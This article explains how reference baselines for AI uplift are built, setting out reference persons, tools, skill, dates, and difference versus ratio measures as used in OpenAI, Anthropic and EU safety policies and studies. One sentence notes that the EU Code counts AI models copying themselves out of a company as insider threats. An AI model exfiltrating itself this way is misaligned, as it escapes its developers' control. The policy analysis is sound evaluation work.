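# Reference baselines for what typical users and developers can do with AI tools

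## What a reference baseline is and why the choice matters

A reference baseline is a level of performance, specified for a particular person with particular tools, that is used as a point of comparison. People working on AI safety usually compare a new model with a baseline to find out how much the model adds to what people could already do. Such comparisons appear in AI companies' safety policies and in statutes. Courts were comparing people's conduct with that of a hypothetical ordinary person long before AI existed.

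OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its riskiest models, requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches that level if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats.

Applying the promise requires deciding which people it covers and what "better than before" is measured against. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could describe a first-year student or a laboratory technician who left the trade ten years ago. "Before" could mean before search engines, before chatbots, or before the model in question came out. OpenAI chose a year as its baseline, while other companies and legislatures have chosen differently. The same model can need safeguards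 under one baseline but not under another.

### The five parts of a baseline

Whoever writes a baseline has five things to settle:

- the reference person, real or hypothetical, whose ability the baseline describes;
- the reference tools, meaning everything that person may use, with AI tools either included or excluded;
- the skill with which the person uses those tools;
- the tasks, together with a measure of performance on them, such as the share of attempts that succeed;
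- the date, since both the tools and people's habits with them change.

Here is an example of a complete baseline, with invented figures. In January 2026, adults with one university course in biology and no degree, using a search engine with ordinary skill and no chatbot, completed 10% of a fixed set of planning exercises to the graders' satisfaction. If any of the five parts is missing, the 10% no longer has a definite meaning.

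Researchers who measure the effects of AI have arrived at similar lists of what a study should specify. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) say every study should specify the population of actors, the information available to them without the model, the scope of the attack, the scoring criteria and the rule for deciding when an effect is large enough to matter. They write that existing studies differ on these points, which makes their results hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly calls for researchers to define their "estimand", the exact quantity they mean to estimate, before collecting data, by naming the population, the treatment, the comparator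 and the outcome.

Neither list has a separate entry for skill or for date, although the guidelines do call for describing participants' experience with AI as part of the population. The reasons for listing both separately come from practitioners. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI access changes human performance. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little benefit for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said that if a study were repeated with the same group six months later, the world would have changed because people would be more familiar with the tools. If a baseline has no date, its meaning can therefore change even though its wording stays the same.

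The parts can also vary within a single document. For the risk that AI speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with what its own researchers could do in 2024, so both the person and the date differ from those in the biology rule.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with the reference tools. Where the measure is a success rate, the usual formula is a subtraction:

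uplift = P(success with reference tools plus new model) − P(success with reference tools)

P stands for the probability that the reference person succeeds. If the reference tools give a 10% chance and the new model raises it to 27%, the uplift is 17 percentage points. Uplift can also be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some studies have found no gain from AI.

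Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prefer to divide:

uplift ratio = P(success with reference tools plus new model) ÷ P(success with reference tools)

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Because the ratio has no units, they argue, it can be used to compare studies that measured performance in different ways, from accuracy to ratings of quality. This is doubtful for ratings, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. An expert score that rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 doubles, but the same improvement on a scale of 1 to 11 is from 3 to 5, an increase of only two-thirds.

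Subtracting the baseline and dividing by it can rank the same results in opposite order. Suppose a new model raises success from 1% to 5% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another. The second gain is larger by subtraction (20 points against 4), but the first is larger by division (a factor of 5 against 1.5).

Real data shows a similar pattern. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real jobs from the labour market, reports the effect of adding human feedback to three AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). This is the reverse of adding AI to a person, but the arithmetic is the same. The agents' success rates rose by similar amounts, 11.5 to 14 percentage points, but the gains relative to each agent's starting rate ranged from 29% to 71%. An agent with a 71% gain must have started below 20%, and one with a 29% gain at roughly 40% or more.

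For a rule about harm, the difference is usually more relevant than the ratio because it measures extra successes. If 1,000 people attempt each of the two invented tasks, the model produces 40 more successes on the first and 200 more on the second. The ratio is more informative when the baseline is near zero, where a gain of a few percentage points may make an impossible task possible. When the baseline is exactly zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning sign that the model has given someone an ability they completely lacked.

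When the measured baseline success rate is zero, though, a single chance success can change the ratio greatly. Suppose none of 20 people succeeds with the reference tools and 4 of 20 succeed with the model. The ratio is infinite, and the difference is 20 percentage points. If one person in the first group had succeeded by luck, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 15 points. It is safest to publish both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

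### One model, three baselines

In this invented example, a company's policy requires safeguards for any model with an uplift of 15 percentage points or more on a certain task. The reference person succeeds 5% of the time unaided, 10% with a search engine, and 22% with a search engine and last year's chatbot. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the person succeeds 27% of the time with the new model, whichever older tools they also have.

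| Reference tools | Success with reference tools | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio | Reaches 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 27% | 22 points | 5.4 | Yes |
| Search engine | 10% | 27% | 17 points | 2.7 | Yes |
| Search engine and last year's chatbot | 22% | 27% | 5 points | 1.2 | No |

The model and the threshold are the same in every row. Only a company that adopts the third baseline can release the model as it stands.

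All three differences are correct, but they answer different questions. The 22-point difference compares a person with no tools to a person with the latest ones. The search engine accounts for 5 of those points, last year's chatbot for 12, and the new model for the remaining 5. An official who wants to know how capable the public has become needs the 22-point figure. To judge whether holding back the new model would prevent anything, the official needs the 5-point figure, because people who cannot get the new model will keep using the old one. The top row is the hardest to defend in practice because it can make unassisted people look weaker than they are. To avoid this, Vaccaro and colleagues let people in their no-AI condition keep search engines, documentation and other common tools.

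The third baseline also has a weakness. If the company compares each new tool only with the tools that came just before it, the success rate rises by 5, 12 and then 5 points. None of these increases reaches the 15 points that would trigger safeguards, even though people have gone from succeeding one time in twenty to more than one time in four. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

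Using the ratio changes the threshold again. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be large enough to detect. If the company used 5 as its threshold, the new model would cross it only against the unaided baseline. No model could cross it against the third baseline, because five times 22% is 110%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI assistance. In the invented example, a threshold worded this way would leave unclear whether the second or the third row applies.

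### Thresholds, benchmark scores and human-level targets

A capability threshold is the level at which safeguards or legal duties begin. In the example, the threshold is 15 points, and the baseline is the row from which uplift is measured. The choice of baseline can affect how strict a rule is as much as the threshold does, though rule-makers tend to argue over the threshold because it looks like the part that sets the strictness. Moving the baseline from the second row to the third lowers the measured uplift by 12 points, which has the same effect on this model as keeping the second row and raising the threshold from 15 points to 27.

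Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an experimental design that makes other confusions easier to sort out. Researchers would run the same tasks under at least three conditions: people without AI, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. Uplift is the difference between how well people do with AI and how well they do without it.

A benchmark score measures how well an AI model, working alone, does on a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring. A high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real work, because they may not know what to ask for or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

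A human-level target compares the AI system alone with people alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes such a comparison to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and each system's score would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. This ranks the system among people but doesn't measure how much it helps someone who uses it. A model that falls well short of specialists may still help a novice a great deal, while one that beats nearly everyone at some task may add very little if a search engine already turns up the answer.

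A baseline also differs from a minimum competence requirement, such as the pass mark in a driving test, which sets how well a person must perform. A baseline describes how well the reference person does perform, so a baseline of 10% does not imply that succeeding one time in ten is acceptable.

### What evaluators, regulators and courts use baselines for

Evaluators need to measure the baseline, and the most reliable way to do so is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a control arm, which has only the reference tools, or a treatment arm, which also has the model. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in other respects, so the difference between their success rates estimates the uplift.

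Researchers use the word "baseline" loosely for both a control arm and a "before" measurement of the same people, but the two are different. The study by Gupta and colleagues contains an example of each. In one comparison, some participants planned with the model from the outset, while a control arm had only internet access through a traditional search engine. In another, participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of a further day's work.

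The control arm also has to match the baseline in the policy that the trial is meant to inform. If the policy's baseline is people without chatbots but the control arm has chatbots, even a flawless trial will measure a different effect from the one the policy concerns.

Regulators use baselines to decide which risks a law covers. California's SB 53 (2025), a statute on large AI developers, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This baseline is incomplete because it specifies the tools but not who is searching or how well they search. It is also based on the availability of information rather than on anyone's success in using it. The closest match in the invented example is the search-engine row, because last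 year's chatbot would itself run on a foundation model.

Courts usually reason about what a hypothetical person would have done or understood, because they seldom have a success rate to consult. Under European Union law, a judge deciding whether a commercial practice is misleading considers its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, the level of conduct it expects from a reasonable person or professional. This baseline is also a minimum requirement, because a defendant who falls below it may have to pay for the resulting harm.

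## Who counts as a typical user or developer

Courts, companies and researchers usually describe their reference person with words like "average", "typical" or "ordinary". These words have at least four meanings, and a person who is typical in one sense can be very unusual in another.

### Four meanings of "typical"

"Typical" can refer to the mean of everyone's use or scores, or to the median person when everyone is ranked. Some writers use it to mean a minimally competent person, who has just enough skill to count as a user or developer. In law, the word often describes the person a rule expects people to be. The "average consumer" of EU law is an expectation of this sort, since judges don't calculate how observant consumers are on average.

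Researchers can find the mean and the median by observing people, but the other two meanings also require someone to decide how much skill is enough or how carefully people ought to behave.

The mean and the median can also be far apart. Here is an invented group of 100 chatbot users:

| Number of users | Messages per user per week | Total messages |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 |
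| 8 | 70 | 560 |
| 2 | 1,120 | 2,240 |

A group of 100 people sends 4,000 messages, so the mean is 40, but the median is 10. Ninety of them send 20 messages or fewer and the other ten send at least 70, so nobody is close to the mean. The two heaviest users send more than half of the messages. Without them, the mean would fall to 18 and the median would still be 10.

It is easy to confuse the median user with the mean user. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a policy report on the gap between what AI tools can do and how people use them, defines a typical user as the median subscriber to its Plus plan and a power user as one at the 95th percentile. By its measure, the power user gets seven times as much out of the model as the typical user. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, making the same comparison with "the average user". In the invented group, the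 95th-percentile user sends seven times as many messages as the median user but only 1.75 times as many as the mean. OpenAI's ratio to the mean could also be well below seven, but it can't be calculated from the two percentiles alone.

The median becomes harder to interpret when a baseline covers several abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They write that a system scoring above the human median on all ten would match at least half of their human sample. That is true for each faculty, but far fewer than half of the people are likely to be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, but someone in the middle on everything is still a composite that few real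 people match.

### Novices, educated adults and the whole world

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closest to the minimally competent person. This definition sets a minimum level of knowledge but no maximum beyond the ordinary meaning of "novice". It also doesn't specify whether a model has to help the weakest person who qualifies or only a fairly typical one. If a model greatly helped people with a biology degree but didn't help people who had taken one course, OpenAI could reasonably argue either way about whether it helps novices.

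For its higher "Critical" level in biology, the framework replaces the novice with "an expert", whom it doesn't define. Its cybersecurity levels have no reference person and instead describe what the model itself can do, such as carrying out an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-protected target. This difference fits the risks OpenAI describes at the High level, where it is concerned that more people could carry out biological attacks with known agents and that automation could increase the number of cyberattacks.

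Burnell and colleagues set a higher minimum by including only adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. Leaving out children and adults with less schooling probably raises the human median, which makes it harder for an AI system to reach.

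Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, leave nobody out. They propose measuring the difficulty of any test question by the share of the whole world population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the difficulty level, p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

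Researchers have no test results for a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate them. For one question in PISA, an international school assessment, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates his stride to his pace. Of the 15-year-olds tested, 19% got it right. Romero and colleagues give a model this figure and a description of the pupils, and ask it to estimate what share of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for differences in schooling, forgetting, health and cognitive decline.

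They tested the method by giving models the results of one subgroup and asking them to estimate the full sample's result, which was already known. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own result would have been off by about 7. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science assessment of schoolchildren in many countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83). This is a serious weakness because extrapolating to the whole world requires adjusting for the same kind of differences between countries, and for adults as well as children.

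Romero and colleagues themselves object to the idea of an "average human". The world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI system can outperform it more easily than it can outperform healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China can dominate the results and hide what people in small countries or minorities know. The language models that make the estimates also have Western and English-speaking biases. The researchers respond that they use the world population only to fix a unit of measurement, much as people once based the metre on the size of the Earth. Anyone can then use the unit to measure a particular group.

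### The EU's ten-person attacker

The most detailed description of a person or group in these documents concerns a team of hackers. It comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by non-state actors who

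- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

This definition is much more specific than OpenAI's definition of a novice. A company could hire ten such professionals, give them the money and time, and see whether they can break in. But the definition doesn't specify which AI tools the team has or at what date, and a team with capable AI agents might get considerably further than the same people without them.

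The Code uses this definition for security planning. Each provider must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop from stealing or leaking the model. Insiders are a separate category, which covers disgruntled employees and AI models that copy themselves out of the company. These categories don't describe ordinary users. Anyone who used the ten professionals as the baseline for the public would greatly overestimate what the public can do, and could miss a large uplift for less skilled people.

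The level of detail is still worth copying. An equally specific description of an ordinary user might be an adult who has taken one university biology course, works alone for 40 hours over a month, has EUR 200 to spend and no laboratory, and has used a chatbot weekly for six months.

### Describing a developer

The *Preparedness Framework* also refers to developers when it defines the High level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The researchers are the reference persons, and the comparison to an engineer describes how much help the model gives them.

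"Mid-career" describes experience, which isn't enough to predict how a developer will perform with or without AI. Two developers, Ana and Ben, might each have ten years' experience. Ana has maintained the same payment system for six years and has never handed a task to an AI agent. Ben joined her team on Monday and has worked with several agents every day for the past year. When a bug appears, Ana remembers a similar one and fixes it in an hour. Ben would need a day to read the code, and an agent might save him most of that day. The same agent might save Ana no time, or slow her down if she has to explain the system to it and check its work.

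A trial of people like Ana would show little uplift and a trial of people like Ben would show a lot, even though "developers with ten years' experience" would accurately describe the participants in both. A usable description therefore also has to cover familiarity with the codebase and practice with AI agents, for example "five to ten years of professional experience, at least six months on this codebase, and weekly use of coding agents for at least three months".

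The same problem affects measures based on working time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. Romero and colleagues consider this more meaningful than an ordinary benchmark score but point out that it relies on a very specific sample of people. A task that takes one person an hour could take another person eight.

Job titles are also becoming less useful for deciding who is a developer. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a regular publication on how companies use its products, reports that many developers no longer write code by hand and instead set up tasks for agents and review the results. People in other jobs have started using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between February and June 2026, its weekly users at business customers grew 5-fold in engineering, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal work, though the numbers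 outside engineering probably started small. In design, coding accounts for almost 60% of messages to agents.

If a survey counts everyone who uses a coding agent as a developer, newcomers like these can lower the median experience even when engineers are as experienced as before. A rule about "typical developers" should specify whether it includes such newcomers.

### How far ordinary and heavy users differ

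The sevenfold gap in OpenAI's January 2026 report is in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Power users used almost three times as many of these tokens per message. If both figures describe the same people, power users also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages.

The same report includes 2025 figures on people with paid ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. Among those active each month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Most had therefore tried each of these features, but the figures don't show how often they used them.

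OpenAI found a larger gap between companies. Each month it ranks its business customers by the amount of text its models produce per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as much text per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was 11.7-fold in information and technology and 5.3-fold in manufacturing. At the leading firms, 21% of active users used plugins, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools, each week, compared with 9% at the typical firms.

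These figures are a limited guide to individual use because each is a mean across a company's active users, and a few people running agents all day can raise it considerably. There may be very few people at a median company whose use is close to its average. Agents working on long tasks also produce far more text than a chat does, so part of the growth since January may come from the same people switching to agents.

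Heavy use doesn't prove skill either. OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be far more valuable than a long one. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the January report for equating the use of reasoning with productivity, and notes that OpenAI itself would benefit most from increased use. The criticism is fair, because a person who asks one good question may use far fewer tokens than someone who asks ten confused ones.

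Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring skill in the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models. It found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the study sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and defined experienced users as those who had used Claude for at least six months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that their success rate was about 5 percentage points higher before adjustment and about 4 points higher after accounting for the task, the model, the type of use and the country.

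An advantage of four points is modest next to a sevenfold difference in use. The two results come from different companies and measure different things, but together they give no reason to think that someone who uses AI seven times as much is close to seven times as capable. Some of the four points may not come from practice, since people who got poor results early on may have given up before reaching six months. Claude also judged the success of each conversation from the transcript, which can't show whether the advice worked once the person tried it.

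### People missing from the usage data

All these figures come from companies' records of their own customers, so they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. In the invented group of 100 users, adding 150 people who never use a chatbot would lower the mean from 40 messages to 16 and the median from 10 to zero. A rule about what "ordinary people" can do with AI needs to be based on the lower numbers, because they describe the public rather than only users.

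The January report also leaves out many customers. To compare people with the same access, OpenAI measured reasoning use only among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. That excludes people with free accounts, subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and people who reach the models through other software. OpenAI warns that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen. This may help explain why average reasoning use was highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer countries.

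Other datasets have different gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) includes free accounts but leaves out accounts that employers and other institutions manage. OpenAI's figures on the languages people use with ChatGPT cover only adults who were active in the previous seven days, so they exclude teenagers and people who use it once a month. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) says it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside people's sessions, and reports the first results of a survey it launched in April to learn about them.

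Company records can also misclassify the people they do include. A programmer who works with Claude all day and occasionally asks ChatGPT for a recipe would appear as a heavy user in Anthropic's data and a light user in OpenAI's.

### Three people who are hard to classify

Under OpenAI's definition, a virologist who has never used a chatbot belongs with the "expert" of the Critical level, not with novices. She may succeed at many tasks without help, and may get little from the model until she has practiced using it.

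The opposite case is a person with no scientific training who has spent two years building things with AI agents. If "relevant technical background" means a background in biology or chemistry, he doesn't qualify as a novice either, because he lacks the minimum background. He might still get more out of a model than a biology student would, since he knows how to break a problem into steps and make the model check its work. He might also fail because he can't recognise a wrong answer about biology. A trial that follows the definition strictly would exclude him, so its results wouldn't show how well he does. OpenAI could clarify the definition by stating whether skill with AI counts as relevant.

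The third person is a developer who has relied on AI for so long that she no longer works well without it. Suppose she used to complete 60% of a set of tasks alone and 80% with AI. Two years later, she still completes 80% with AI but only 45% alone. Her measured uplift has risen from 20 to 35 percentage points, although the AI is no more useful than before. The 45% is the right baseline for predicting what would happen if her tools stopped working. A researcher who wants to know how much AI has added to what she could do before she depended on it needs the 60% figure, but may no longer be able to measure it.

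Her case also shows how the meanings of "typical" differ. If most developers eventually worked as she does, she would be the median developer. An employer or a court could still expect developers to be able to check code without AI, and she might not meet that standard.

### One reference person or several

Critics can object that any single reference person suits some groups better than others. A sample of adults with an upper secondary education excludes everyone who had to leave school early. A reference based on the world population gives the most weight to the largest countries. Company data covers only people who can afford a subscription, or at least have an account. A warning that is clear to a typical Plus subscriber may confuse someone who has never used a chatbot. Safeguards designed around a biology student may do nothing to stop a skilled AI user with no training in biology.

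The usual reply is to define several reference persons and report results for each, as Romero and colleagues suggest doing on their common scale. Pupils in PISA, for instance, might score above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it on everyday knowledge. OpenAI already uses a novice and an expert for different levels of biological risk, and the EU's Code separates outside attackers from insiders.

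Using separate profiles instead of an average user can change a decision. Suppose that 80% of a population are science students new to AI, 5% are experienced scientists and 15% are skilled AI users without scientific training. A new model raises their success rates by 4, 2 and 18 percentage points respectively. The average uplift is 6 points, so a policy that applied a 15-point threshold to the average would not require safeguards. A policy that applied the same threshold to each profile would require them because of the third group, which is also the group most likely to do damage with the model's help if its members wanted to.

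Separate profiles are therefore better than an average for rules about misuse. They make testing more expensive, because each profile needs enough participants. Using more profiles, such as ten, also makes it more likely that one will appear to cross the threshold by chance, even if the model helps nobody very much. A company that wants to avoid safeguards could also define its profiles so that the people the model helps most are spread thinly among them. Both risks are smaller if the rule specifies a few profiles before testing begins and states whether one profile crossing the threshold is enough.

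## Which tools the reference person is assumed to have

A policy that names a reference person also needs an assumption about which tools that person has. The options range from no tools to everything now on the market, and those in between exclude some or all AI. Policies usually give a year, a phrase such as "publicly available", or a class of AI that doesn't count instead of listing tools, so readers have to work out which tools the person would have.

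### No tools

A baseline without tools measures what people know and can work out alone. It suits questions about dependence, such as how accurately a nurse could calculate a dose if the hospital's computers failed.

Closed-book tests also favor a model working alone over a person, even though neither may look anything up. A language model's training data includes much of the public internet, so the test keeps the person from using material that the model has already learned from.

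This baseline is of little use for rules about misuse, because someone planning an attack wouldn't give up search engines.

### Internet only

Giving the reference person the internet but no chatbot is meant to show what a model adds to public information. When RAND, a US research organisation, studied whether language models helped people plan biological attacks, it gave its comparison group only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI companies' safety thresholds, calls the RAND exercise the closest published counterpart in biology to a detailed study of cyberattacks.

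When search engines only returned links, "internet only" and "no AI" meant nearly the same thing. Search engines now often show an AI-generated answer above the links, so a participant who uses one may get help from a language model without opening a chatbot or breaking the trial's rules.

In the earlier invented figures, the reference person succeeded 10% of the time with a search engine, 22% with a search engine and last year's chatbot, and 27% with the new model. If half of the control arm reads AI-written answers and gains as much from them as from last year's chatbot, the control arm succeeds 16% of the time instead of 10%. The measured uplift then falls from 17 percentage points to 11, and a company with a 15-point threshold for safeguards would conclude that its model needs none.

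The general relationship is:

measured uplift = uplift over a search engine without AI − (c × g)

Here c is the share of the control arm that gets AI help and g is the average gain from that help, in percentage points. In the example, c = 0.5 and g = 12, so the trial misses 6 points.

Researchers can't easily correct for this afterwards. The usual correction for participants who receive the wrong treatment divides the measured effect by the difference in uptake between the arms. In the example, that gives 11 ÷ 0.5 = 22 points. This is too high because the correction assumes that the contaminated half had the new model rather than something weaker. Dropping everyone who saw an AI answer can also bias the result, because participants who ask more questions are more likely to see one and may also be better at the task.

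It is better to prevent the problem by blocking AI answers in the participants' browsers and recording the pages they open. Participants could still open web pages that people wrote with chatbots. A copy of the web saved before a certain date would exclude those pages, but it would not be the internet people actually use. Researchers could also leave the AI answers in and describe the control arm as "internet search in October 2026, including AI-written answers". The trial would then answer a different but still good question, which is what the model adds to present-day search.

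A baseline contaminated by existing AI use can also make AI look more harmful than it is. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by comparing expected yearly harm with and without AI. For harm without AI, they use USD 500 billion, an early 2026 estimate based on victim surveys and security spending, but some of those victims may already have been attacked with AI. Their calculation treats additional attacks as a fraction of the baseline, so a baseline that is too high makes the estimate of extra harm too high as well. Their illustrative figure for public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is USD 67.9 billion a year. If AI had already caused a tenth of the USD 500 billion, the same method would give about USD 61 billion.

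### The tools of a named year

A fixed-date baseline shows how much people's abilities have changed since a chosen year. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk measures a novice's gain against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The baseline stays the same for every model, so small improvements from one model to the next add up to a noticeable gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the model being tested and how much from earlier models.

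Some AI tools were already available in 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Under a literal reading, the novice has both. "Unlimited access" is also generous, since a real novice in 2021 might not have been able to afford journals or specialist software. These assumptions make the reference person more capable, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

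OpenAI uses a different baseline when it decides which kinds of risk to track. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that people couldn't bring about the outcome with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) and without frontier AI. This definition explicitly excludes frontier AI from the reference person's tools, while the novice threshold relies on the year to exclude it.

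The "net new" test also covers the scale of an outcome, the type of attacker and the cost. Suppose an attack cost EUR 1 million to carry out in 2021 and costs EUR 10,000 with AI (these are invented figures). A baseline that recorded only whether anyone could carry out the attack would miss that it is newly available for EUR 10,000.

Researchers can no longer run a trial to measure what people could do in 2021, because participants would keep what they have learned from chatbots since then, even without access to one during the trial. Test results from that time help only if they cover similar people and similar tasks. Otherwise the baseline has to come from expert judgement.

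That judgement is hard to check in biology, where Anterola and colleagues define their baseline as the chance of success before generative AI was available. Researchers can compare estimates for cyberattacks with breach reports and records of known vulnerabilities, but there have been so few sophisticated biological attacks that experts have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would have done at each stage. Careful questioning can make these estimates more precise but can't show that they are right.

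A fixed year can also conflict with a moving baseline in the same document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, sorts biological and chemical capabilities into tiers. A Tier 1 model gives experts minor help, or offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", which change over time. For Tier 2, OpenAI repeats the novice test, which uses 2021 tools as the baseline.

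Search engines keep improving, so comparing a model with today's search engine can give a different result from comparing it with the tools of 2021. In an invented example, a novice succeeds at a task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with today's search engine and its AI answers, and 28% with a new model. The model adds 3 points over the search engine, which sounds like Tier 1, and 18 points over the 2021 tools, which could well be Tier 2. A cautious company would apply the higher tier, but the tiers would be easier to tell apart if their descriptions compared models with the same tools.

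OpenAI may soon change its baseline. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was doing so because models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by 18 November 2026, when it released *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment. The April 2025 text, with its 2021 and 2024 baselines, is therefore the latest known version.

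### AI research in 2024 and AI research without AI

For the risk that AI speeds up its own development, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline instead of a 2021 one. Researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024, so this baseline includes a good deal of AI. It would be a poor choice for measuring AI's total effect on research, but a reasonable one for checking whether research has sped up sharply since OpenAI started watching for it.

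A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement in either of two ways. It can be an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or it can cause a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

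Anthropic's test is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Attributing a doubling to AI requires comparing the actual pace with how fast the same company would be advancing today, with the same staff and chips, if its researchers had no AI tools. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, because the researchers have these tools.

The two tests can give different results. In an invented example, a company needed 20 weeks for a certain amount of progress in 2024. With the people and chips it has added since, it could now make the same progress in 10 weeks without AI, and with AI it takes 5. The company is four times as fast as it was in 2024, which falls short of OpenAI's factor of five. But it is twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it meets Anthropic's test if the acceleration lasts.

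The result depends on the company's estimate of 10 weeks. If the true figure were 7 weeks, AI would have sped up the work by a factor of only 1.4. One way to make the estimate is to ask researchers how long a project would have taken without AI, but they may have forgotten what working without it was like. Another is to take AI away from some teams for a month, but those teams would be out of practice and would still be using code and training data that AI had helped produce.

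OpenAI's 2024 pace is easier to look up, but more staff and more chips can also shorten the time. Because OpenAI's wording requires the model to cause the improvement, someone still has to separate the model's contribution from everything else the company has changed since 2024.

Anterola and colleagues try to put the companies' tests on a common scale by measuring progress against a trend in benchmark scores. They propose a shared minimum threshold of five times the trend rate of progress for at least three months. That would produce 15 months of progress in three, a gain of 12 months, which is the same gain as a year at double the trend rate. By this measure, they find that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds can be equivalent if OpenAI's "several months" means three.

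The equivalence holds only if all the baselines are the same. A trend line through recent years includes progress that researchers made with AI's help, so it probably rises faster than it would have without AI. Doubling that trend is harder than doubling the pace without AI.

### Everything except certain kinds of AI

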